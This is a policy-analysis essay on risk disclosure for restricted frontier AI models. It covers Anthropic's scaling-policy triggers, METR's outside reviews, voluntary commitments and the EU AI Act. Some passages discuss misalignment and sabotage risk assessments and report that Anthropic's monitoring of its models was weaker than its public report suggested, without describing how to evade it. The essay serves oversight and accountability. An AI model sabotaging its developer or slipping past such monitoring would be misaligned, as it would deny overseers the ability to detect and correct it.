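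Anthropic also requires reviewers to have experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in the company. The individuals involved may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Anthropic wants reviewers whose reputation gives them a reason to be candid and whose income does not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them.

The policy requires a full review only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning its readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. The redaction condition is a sensible test, but Anthropic's own leaders and governing bodies decide whether a report meets it. They face some internal pressure to decide honestly because many employees can read the full report and object.

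The first condition is a poor fit for restricted models. In version 3.0, Anthropic judged whether a model was highly capable only by how much it could speed up AI research. A restricted model that was very good at hacking or biology might not qualify, so Anthropic could redact most of its account of those dangers without having to commission a review. Version 3.2 reduced this problem in April. Anthropic says the new version lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewer.

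Outside review can lead a developer to change its public report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. METR published its original and updated reviews, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers could see how its view changed.

Review takes time, however. METR's reviews of the August report came out on October 20 and November 5. The second covered models as they stood on July 15, almost four months earlier, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in the meantime.

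### What METR saw and what the public saw

METR's three publications on Anthropic in October and November 2026, written under different terms, are the best available test of combining redaction with outside review.

| METR publication | What METR used | What Anthropic could do to METR's text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 20, on misalignment | Only the internal August risk report | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions |
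| November 5, on automated research in the August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Redact any non-public information | METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| November 5, on research acceleration | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

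In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

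The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from these examples that Anthropic's monitoring, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had reason to withhold the examples, since a dishonest customer could learn from them how to avoid detection. But it should have taken them into account when deciding how confidently to describe the monitoring in the public version. The reviewers showed this was possible by telling readers that the monitoring was weaker than it appeared, without explaining how to get past it.

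Anthropic let METR publish this criticism without redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback. But Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. If a developer can veto reviews, the public may see only the ones it is willing to tolerate. The terms later improved. According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

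For the November study of research acceleration, METR had much better access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

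Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained in the report that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and state which findings depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down.

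The remaining benchmark evidence is too weak to establish METR's conclusion by itself. Bot Mutiny gives METR's main estimate from that evidence as 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. A skeptical reader could conclude from these numbers that progress had barely sped up. METR was more confident because it had seen other evidence, so the public had to rely heavily on its judgment.

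Anthropic's redactions are partly for safety, since faster rivals could produce dangerous models sooner, but they also protect its lead. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Outsiders can't tell which reason led to any particular redaction. Anthropic could have labeled each redaction with its reason and published rounded figures where the exact ones were sensitive. But METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

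A developer can also limit a review by controlling what the reviewer sees. During METR's review, Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

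In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. Legislators could then examine the evidence without giving it to rival developers. If Anthropic or METR had published a fingerprint of the unredacted assessment on November 5, a committee could also check that it had received the same text.

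## What voluntary commitments require for restricted models

Redaction and outside review matter only if a developer produces a risk document. Some laws require one, and developers have also voluntarily promised to publish them. Each promise depends on a particular event, such as a "public release" or a "launch". A developer that supplies a model only to vetted customers may be able to argue that the event never happened.

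The table applies seven commitments to a hypothetical developer that supplies a new frontier model to 50 vetted companies and nobody else. Seven US companies made the earliest commitment at the White House in July 2023. The G7 governments issued a code of conduct that October through their Hiroshima process. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The other four are individual companies' own safety frameworks.

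| Commitment | Trigger for publication | Would supplying 50 vetted companies trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | "new significant model public releases" | Probably not |
| G7 code, 2023 | "new significant releases" | Probably, if the release counts as significant |
| Seoul, 2024 | No release event | Arguably, unless an exception applies |
| Anthropic, version of July 2026 | "publicly deploy", plus a separate rule for internal models | Depends on what "publicly" means |
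| OpenAI, version of April 2025 | "major deployments" | Only if the deployment counts as major |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 versions | None for the public; a severe risk can lead to sharing with governments | No |
| Amazon, version of February 2025 | "launch" of a frontier model | Probably |

### The international commitments

At the White House, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised a report for every significant public release of a model more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. The duty covers only public releases because its stated purpose was to help users understand the systems they use, and a developer can inform 50 customers privately. But that purpose does not cover people whom a model could harm even if they never use it.

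The same companies also promised to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments. That promise did not depend on a public release. So even in 2023, a developer with a restricted model had some reason to brief officials, but not the public.

The G7 code calls for transparency reports on "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems", not just public releases. Read literally, it covers Claude Mythos Preview. The drafters may not have chosen the wording with restricted models in mind, because few developers were then supplying frontier models only to vetted customers. Since 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they apply the code. The answers mostly describe company practices, so they are a poor substitute for a report on a particular model.

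In Seoul, companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development and use, including before deployment, and to report the models' capabilities and limitations publicly. Neither promise depends on who can buy the model. The companies also promised to be open about how they manage risk, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

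It is unclear whether the proportionality test applies to both the risk and commercial information exceptions or only to the latter. If it applies to both, a company must weigh the risk of publishing against the benefit, and should publish any system card that does more good than harm. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk is enough to justify withholding, and a company can withhold almost any useful account of a dangerous model.

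A company that relies on an exception should still give the details to "trusted actors", including its home government, "as appropriate". This could work well for a restricted model, since a national testing agency could read details that attackers should not see. But Anthropic's home government is the United States, so unless American officials shared the details, a full briefing in Washington would not have helped the European regulators who complained in April 2026 that they lacked information about Mythos Preview.

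### How company frameworks describe the trigger

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, commits the company to publishing information about test results and the reasons for its deployment decisions for "major deployments". OpenAI must test every new frontier model it plans to deploy externally, but it may not have to publish an assessment of each one. "Major" could refer to the number of customers or to the danger. If it refers to customers, OpenAI could launch GPT-5.5-Cyber for selected defenders without a system card and argue that it had kept its promise. If it refers to danger, a model such as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated Critical, would need a system card even if it had only ten customers.

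A developer may also publish less about a model it does not consider "frontier", even if the model is widely available. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to ordinary software developers without a system card, saying that it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its disclosure commitment on a model's level of risk rather than its release. If a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company aims to tell the appropriate government authorities. This commitment could apply to a restricted model or even an internal one. However, a developer could count customer vetting as a mitigation, and the commitment would then no longer apply. The company's 2025 revisions also call for safety reviews before external launches and some large internal deployments, but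 these reviews take place inside the company.

Google normally publishes model cards. In March 2025, it gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro under the label "experimental" and published the card about three weeks later, having explained that the card would come with general availability. Google thus treated a model that anyone could try as not yet fully released, which makes it easier to treat a model for 50 companies as not fully released either.

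In its framework, Amazon promises safety information in connection with the "launch" of a frontier model. This is one of the broader triggers because, in ordinary usage, a company can launch a product for selected customers, though a "preview" might not count as a launch.

Anthropic has used several triggers for publication. Its October 2024 policy promised "key information related to the evaluation and deployment of our models", apart from sensitive details, and did not limit this promise to public deployments. According to Anthropic's list of past changes, that version also had separate safeguard rules for deployments to "sufficiently trusted users". This category covered restricted models but did not determine what Anthropic had to publish about them.

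When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Because the commitment depends only on capability, it would cover Mythos Preview no matter who could use the model, but it set no deadline and covered only the risk of a model acting against its developer. In its first risk report, published later that February, Anthropic described system cards as documents it publishes "each time we release a model".

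### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Section 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, sets different publication rules for models that the company "publicly deploy[s]" and models it deploys internally. If a publicly deployed model is significantly more capable than those in the latest risk report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how it changes that report's analysis. For an internal model, Anthropic must publish the same kind of discussion within 30 days of determining that the model is "in scope", meaning that it could pose significant risks "above and beyond those posed by our public models". The policy does not define public deployment.

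| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Version 3.0 takes effect, and Anthropic gives its staff an early version of Mythos Preview |
| Several weeks before April 7 | Launch partners begin using the model |
| April 2 | Version 3.1 takes effect |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and publishes its system card and alignment risk update |

*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company probably broke the rule on public deployment. The argument has four steps:

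1. In the system card, Anthropic cited this rule and stated that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in its latest risk report. It therefore seems to have accepted that the rule applied by April 7.
2. Ordinary customers could not use the model on April 7, so "public deployment" must include supplying a model to selected organizations.
3. The launch partners were also selected organizations, and they had been using the model for weeks.
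4. The duty to publish therefore arose when the partners got access, and Anthropic published weeks late.

The best defense the author could think of was that Anthropic counted only the later extension to over 40 additional organizations as public deployment. The author found no principled reason to exclude the launch partners. They included Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose software reaches most of the internet, so a misbehaving model could do more damage there than at most of the organizations added later. It is also unclear whether the additional organizations had to wait until April 7, and even this defense would fail if they got access earlier.

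One commenter disagreed with the second step, saying that a company publicly deploys a model only when the general public can use it. If so, the rule never applied to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic published its discussion without having to. The commenter suggested that the paragraph in the system card might have come from an older card, or from a draft written when Anthropic still planned a general release.

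Others were unconvinced. One replied that Anthropic itself had invoked the rule. Another complained that the company tends to imply a commitment and then retreat to a narrower technical meaning when criticized. The post's author conceded that the commenter's reading was reasonable but objected that, under it, the policy would cover internal models and generally available models and leave out those in between.

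Anthropic's documents support both sides. In the system card, Anthropic paraphrased the rule as applying "if we release a model", and in the risk update it described Mythos Preview as "released to a small set of external customers" after internal deployment. Anthropic used the word "release" in both places, which favors the post's argument. But it also left customers' use out of the risk update because the model was not generally available, which suggests that it did not consider the model public.

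The charge is plausible but unproven, since the policy's wording allows either reading. The narrow reading, under which supplying a model to vetted customers is never public deployment, clears Anthropic. But it also means this rule does not require the company to publish anything about a restricted model, however capable the model is.

Because Anthropic waited to publish, readers had a few weeks' less warning. The delay may have helped by letting partners start repairing their software before attackers heard about the model. But section 3.1 does not allow Anthropic to delay publication for this reason.

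### The weaker argument about internal use

The post also addresses whether Anthropic missed the 30-day deadline for internal models. Anthropic published its discussion 42 days after it gave staff access to Mythos Preview, but the 30 days run from when Anthropic determines that a model is in scope, not from when staff start using it. If it made that determination on March 8 or later, it published in time. The policy sets no deadline for the determination, so a developer could delay making it and thereby put off the duty to publish.

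It is also uncertain whether Mythos Preview was in scope. Version 3.0 covers only four kinds of risk: help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by the model, and automated research. The critics' most promising argument concerns sabotage. Anthropic judged this risk very low but higher than before, and wrote in the system card that the model had "the potential to significantly affect our previous risk assessment".

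The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, whether Mythos Preview was in scope, and it answered that there was a strong case that it was. It reasoned that "significant" describes the increase over earlier models, so a rise from one low level to another could count. The author was less sure, because the word could also mean that the increase must be large in absolute terms. Anthropic wrote its long risk update to find out how large the increase was, so the update's length is not evidence that the increase was large.

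Version 3.0 also automatically covers any internal model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". According to the risk update, staff used Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, but the model could not manage access controls. The author guessed that Anthropic would not regard this as fully autonomous research. On the available evidence, the charge that Anthropic missed the 30-day deadline is weak, but the author's complaint that the rule sets no starting point for the 30 days is much stronger.

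No reply from Anthropic appears in the discussion under the post. Anthropic's updates to its policy page in late April and May do not mention the dispute.

### What later versions changed

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. Section 3.1 still uses "publicly deploy" without defining it, and none of the changes Anthropic lists for versions 3.1 to 3.4 adds a definition.

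Anthropic changed its rule for internal models. Before version 3.1, it compared an internal model's risks with those of its public models. Version 3.1 instead used the risks of models in an earlier risk report, and by version 3.4 the comparison was with every model whose relevant risks Anthropic had publicly analyzed, including in a system card. This avoids repetition, but each published analysis of a more dangerous model also raises the level of risk that the next model must exceed to require a new analysis.

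The range of risks has narrowed too. An internal model could be in scope under version 3.0 because of biological or chemical weapons, but version 3.4 counts only high-stakes misalignment and automated research. Neither version lists hacking, the main reason for restricting Mythos Preview.

Anthropic might develop a model that is far better than its predecessors at hacking or biology but no more likely to misbehave or speed up AI research. It might then use the model internally and supply it to 50 vetted companies. On the narrow reading of "publicly deploy", neither rule in section 3.1 would require a risk discussion, and the next regular risk report would not have to cover the model. On the broad reading, Anthropic would have to publish an analysis when the first customer got access.

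This case may soon arise. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so its safety and security measures could keep up. If it keeps supplying new models to vetted customers during the pause, its publication duties for those models will depend heavily on an undefined term.

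So far, Anthropic has often published more than the narrow reading requires. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August risk report covered an unreleased model that staff were already using heavily. Anthropic called the model one of many exploratory versions it did not intend to release. If a company can publish a risk assessment of an unreleased model, it can also do so for a model released to only 50 customers.

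Anthropic's chief executive used a clearer term when he wrote, in a discussion of legislation, that the company had long advocated risk assessment requirements for "commercially released models" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A model that vetted companies pay for would fit that description fairly easily. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview fit it during the weeks when partners tried the model before the announcement, particularly if they paid nothing.

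### What happens when a developer breaks a commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, oversees the policy and decides how to interpret it. Employees can report possible breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to that officer. Since early 2026, they have also been able to ask about possible violations informally. Anthropic must investigate each report, correct any breach it confirms, and update its board every quarter.

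Under its policy, Anthropic must tell the board if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. It "may" also notify the public, but it doesn't have to. An employee could therefore have reported the timing of the Mythos documents, and the company could have reached a conclusion, without outsiders knowing. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Such a review should catch a late publication, but the reviewer would first have to decide what "publicly deploy" means, and the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the review's result.

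Anthropic has disclosed breaches before. In October 2024, it acknowledged that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it clarified the testing interval and extended it to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. The disclosure was useful, and the longer interval may have been sensible, but Anthropic set the new deadline itself after missing the old one.

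A developer can also withdraw a promise before breaking it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with Anthropic's own plans and a separate set of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company declined to follow unilaterally. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Outsiders could not hold Anthropic to the original promise, but they could see the change because the policy requires the company to publish each new version, with a record of the differences, by the date it takes effect.

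International commitments offer little more protection. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it was meeting them. The commitments set no penalty for violations and name no body to settle the disagreement, so the letter's main effect was publicity. Publicity can still matter to a company that wants to recruit safety researchers or sell to cautious customers. Amodei argues that such pressures lead companies to copy each other's responsible practices.

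Newer agreements have the same weakness. President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to a September report (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up part of its message as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

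Outsiders need to see a commitment's wording to judge whether a company has kept it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described another voluntary framework, which emerged in August from a White House meeting with leading AI companies. If the text stays private, outsiders cannot tell whether it contains a duty to publish, or whether any such duty covers restricted models.

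Legislators have made some of these promises easier to enforce. GovAI observes that company frameworks were a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, under which authorities can impose fines.

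## How the EU AI Act treats restricted models

Anthropic and its critics could disagree about what "publicly deploy" means because Anthropic never defined it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, uses a defined term that does not require public access, so the Act will usually cover a developer that supplies a frontier model to even one vetted company in the EU. However, most of the risk documentation the developer must write goes to regulators, not the public.

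### Which models the Act covers

The Act's basic duties for "general-purpose" AI models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

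The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk, and the Commission, the EU's executive body, can add other models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, even if training has not ended.

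Restricting access to a model does not remove it from the Act's systemic-risk category. A developer can seek an exemption by trying to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the Commission does not accept safeguards such as customer vetting as grounds for an exemption. A model with few users can still pose systemic risk, because the risk can come from foreseeable effects on public safety as well as from reach. For example, a model that is skilled at hacking could endanger public safety with only 50 customers.

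Some dangerous models may still escape the heavier duties. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *The EU AI Act* (2026), warns that a specialized model for finding security flaws or doing biological research might not count as general-purpose. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs could also stay below the threshold, because the guidelines do not count the computing power used to train the larger model. Claude Mythos and OpenAI's cyber variants are general-purpose language models or closely related to them, so the heavier duties almost certainly apply to them.

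### What "placing on the market" means

The Act applies to a developer that places a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as "the first making available" of the model there. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the customer pays.

The Act's definition of "placing on the market" sets no minimum number of customers and does not require that ordinary buyers can get access. Lawmakers could have added such a condition, as they did in the same list when they defined a "publicly accessible space" as one open to an undetermined number of people.

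The guidelines give examples of how a developer can place a model on the market. It can offer the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model, through a cloud service, or by copying the model onto a customer's own computers. None of these examples depends on the number of customers. The free usage that Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners also would not change whether the model counts as placed on the market.

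The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that relies on a narrower reading takes a legal risk.

The Act does not define "commercial activity". In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) interprets the term using the Blue Guide, the Commission's manual on product rules. The guide describes commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context". Supplying a model to the security teams of 50 companies easily fits this description, but lending it to a government laboratory for a free evaluation fits less well.

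### Four ways to supply a restricted model

The table applies the definition and the guidelines to a hypothetical US developer with a frontier model that the public cannot use.

| Who uses the model | Is it on the Union market? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| US companies only | No | A customer's staff in Europe start using it |
| One company in the EU | Yes | The company is only testing it for the developer before launch |
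| A US company that builds it into a service sold in Europe | Yes, once the service is on sale there | Excluding the EU does not change this, but it can shift the duties to the US company |
| The developer's own staff | Disputed | Use that is essential to a service for Europeans makes coverage more likely |

Limiting supply to the US is difficult because many of the obvious customers, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan, have staff in Europe. If a customer's security team in Dublin uses the model with the developer's permission, the developer is arguably supplying it for use on the Union market. A developer that wants to stay outside the Act would therefore need to control where its customers use the model as well as where they are headquartered.

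Supplying a model to one EU customer is enough to place it on the market, because the Act defines placing on the market as the first time a developer makes the model available in the EU. A non-EU developer must appoint a representative in the EU before it places the model on the market.

When **a US customer serves Europeans**, whether it brings a restricted model onto the Union market depends largely on whether the model is part of what it sells. A security company does so if it builds the model into a scanning tool and sells the tool in the EU. This rule does not apply to a bank that uses the model to find flaws in its own software, repairs them, and then serves European clients with the repaired software, because the software does not contain the model.

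In that case, the Commission normally holds the original developer responsible, unless the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the security company takes on the duties for a model it did not build and may not be able to inspect. Slaughter and May describe a similar problem with high-risk AI systems, where many of the duties that users can take over require knowledge or control they lack.

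This case is already realistic. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 would soon be in its partners' security tools. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from building Daybreak into products for others, which makes the problem less likely.

The guidelines do not explain how a developer should exclude the EU. Slaughter and May note that other Commission guidance, on high-risk AI systems, suggests that restrictions in usage terms may not be enough. A developer would be safer if it also blocked access from Europe and required its customers to do the same.

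### Permissive variants and public twins

A developer may not be able to keep a restricted model outside the Act if it already sells a closely related one in Europe. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large training run that gives it its general abilities. It treats anything the developer later builds from that run as the same model, even if it has extra training or different safeguards.

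Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so selling Fable in the EU would place that model on the EU market even if every Mythos customer were American. The same reasoning probably applies to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber. It did not apply to Mythos Preview in April 2026, because that model had no publicly available version.

The developer must then assess the restricted version too. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its definition of "model" includes the most advanced versions and any versions with few or no safeguards. A developer that signs the code must also describe how the versions it sells or uses differ in safeguards and risks. A report on only the public version would therefore be incomplete.

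Under the Code, further training or a change in safeguards can also require an updated report if it materially undermines the argument that the risk is acceptable. The signatory must finish the update before it puts the changed version on the market. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all the sensitive requests in OpenAI's test and Sol almost none, which is very likely a material difference. If a signatory launched a similar variant in Europe, the regulator should have the updated report at launch, even if the developer published its system card months later.

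### Exclusions for research and testing

Two exclusions in Article 2, reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke, might seem to help developers of restricted models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research and development.

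A developer can rely on the exemption in Article 2(8) while it trains a model and lets outside testers probe it, but calling its first customers testers does not extend the exemption. Mythos Preview's launch partners used the model for weeks before the announcement. If they had done so in the EU, the exemption would have depended mainly on whether they were evaluating the model for Anthropic or using it to secure their own software. The Act allows supervised real-world tests of AI systems without treating them as market placement, but only under set conditions, which suggests that lawmakers did not want the label "test" to be enough.

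The exclusion also becomes less useful once the model is on sale. Developers must assess the risks of a systemic-risk model over its whole life, including before launch, so a developer may have no enforceable duties while experimenting but must later account for risks that arose then.

The scientific exclusion in Article 2(6) probably would not apply even to OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, the most plausible candidate for it, as Pistillo's analysis shows. One of the Act's recitals (numbered explanatory passages at the front of an EU law) distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers after deployment. A pharmaceutical company that uses GPT-Rosalind to develop a drug is doing product-oriented research.

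Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to help distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production. In AI, the equivalent of laboratory work might be training a small model with a deliberate fault to study that fault. Pistillo acknowledges that scale is an imperfect guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. But a commercial model that many companies use for their own purposes would be hard to classify as scientific research under any version of this test.

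### Whether internal use counts

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public knew it existed. It is much less clear whether the Act covers such internal use than whether it covers supply to an outside customer.

The simplest argument against coverage comes from the Act's wording. The Act covers an AI *system* (a model combined with other components, such as an interface and tools) when a company puts it into service, including for its own use. It covers a general-purpose *model* only when a company places it on the market. Lawmakers used both triggers in the same sentence, so they presumably meant different things by them.

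One of Pistillo's three replies is that "commercial activity" could include a company's use of a model in its own business, as it does in another EU regulation. He concedes that this reading would remove most of the difference between the two triggers.

He finds an argument from Recital 97 more persuasive. Under this recital, a developer that builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. Employees at AI companies usually use a model with access to code, computing power and internal documents, so internal deployment typically involves a system.

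Pistillo also argues that excluding internal models would be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's internal use of systems built on weaker, specialized models but not its internal use of the most powerful general-purpose models.

Recital 97 also exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the next sentence states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) combines the two sentences, limiting the exception to models without systemic risk. On that reading, the exception would not cover any frontier model.

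The Commission's later guidelines are less clear. Their examples of market placement include internal use, but only if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that writes much of the code behind a company's public products could meet this condition, while one that staff use only to research its successor might not.

Relying so heavily on a recital is a weakness, because recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. Pistillo uses this principle when he rejects a broad reading of Recital 109, and an opponent could use it against his reading of Recital 97. He would probably answer that Recital 97 only clarifies what "placing on the market" means.

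It is also easier to bring an American developer under the Act if its staff in Europe use an internal model than if it keeps the model in California. Pistillo concludes that the whole issue remains open, so European regulators may not receive documents about models that never leave their developers.

### What regulators receive

The developer of a model covered by the Act must prepare several documents for different readers. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sees the most information.

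| Document | AI Office | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | On request | A version explaining abilities and limits | Not required |
| Model Report, under the Code | Full text by launch | Not required | A summary, where necessary |
| Serious incident report | First report within 2 to 15 days | Not required | Not required |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |

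*Article 53* (European Commission) requires technical documentation of how the developer trained and tested the model. For models with systemic risk, *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires developers to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Article 55 does not require them to publish any of this.

The Code requires signatories to address these general duties in a Model Report. In it, a signatory must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. The signatory must also describe the safeguards and their limitations, and provide all relevant test results and any available reports from independent testers. Each relevant test must come with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

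The AI Office therefore receives much of the material that would be most dangerous to publish, including weaknesses in safeguards and possibly worked examples of dangerous tasks. The signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires it. This exception could matter for American developers if the US government prevented them from giving foreign authorities details of a model's hacking abilities.

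The full report is due by the time the developer places the model on the market. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The developer must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models on the market. It must act sooner if changes in the model's use materially undermine its risk assessment, which is relevant to a restricted model whose customer list keeps growing.

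Incident reports are due sooner. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The theft of a model's weights would clearly count as a breach. It is less clear whether the reported intrusion into Mythos Preview would have counted, since the intruders used the model but did not steal its weights.

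### What the public receives

The Act itself requires a developer to publish only one document about a model, a summary of the content used to train it. The summary is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. Oddly, the Act does not require the developer of a restricted hacking model to tell the public how well the model can hack.

According to Margoni and King (2026), this arrangement reflects the principle that sensitive information should go to narrow audiences under confidentiality, while information essential to public accountability should go to everyone. The principle is reasonable, but the Act applies it unevenly. Article 55 does not require developers to publish headline results, such as the finding that a model can carry out a full attack on a simulated company network, even though such results are important for accountability.

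The Code goes further in Measure 10.2, which requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and any details that would weaken those safeguards.

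The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary. A developer of a restricted model could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office has the full report and the developer can brief its few customers privately. But systemic risks threaten people who never use the model, and a public summary is one way to warn them. The Code also tells signatories to interpret its measures in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which supports publication.

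The summary is not required for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. A restricted model that is much more capable than its predecessors should not qualify for this exemption. A permissive variant that accepts far more dangerous requests should not qualify either, at least without strong evidence that vetting makes up for the difference.

Even so, Measure 10.2 is a weak basis for demanding a system card. Developers do not have to sign the Code, and the Commission issues fines for breaches of the Act, which contains no matching duty to publish. A signatory that never published a summary would depart from the Code, but the Commission would probably struggle to fine it for that alone. The Code's separate transparency chapter only recommends publishing technical documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

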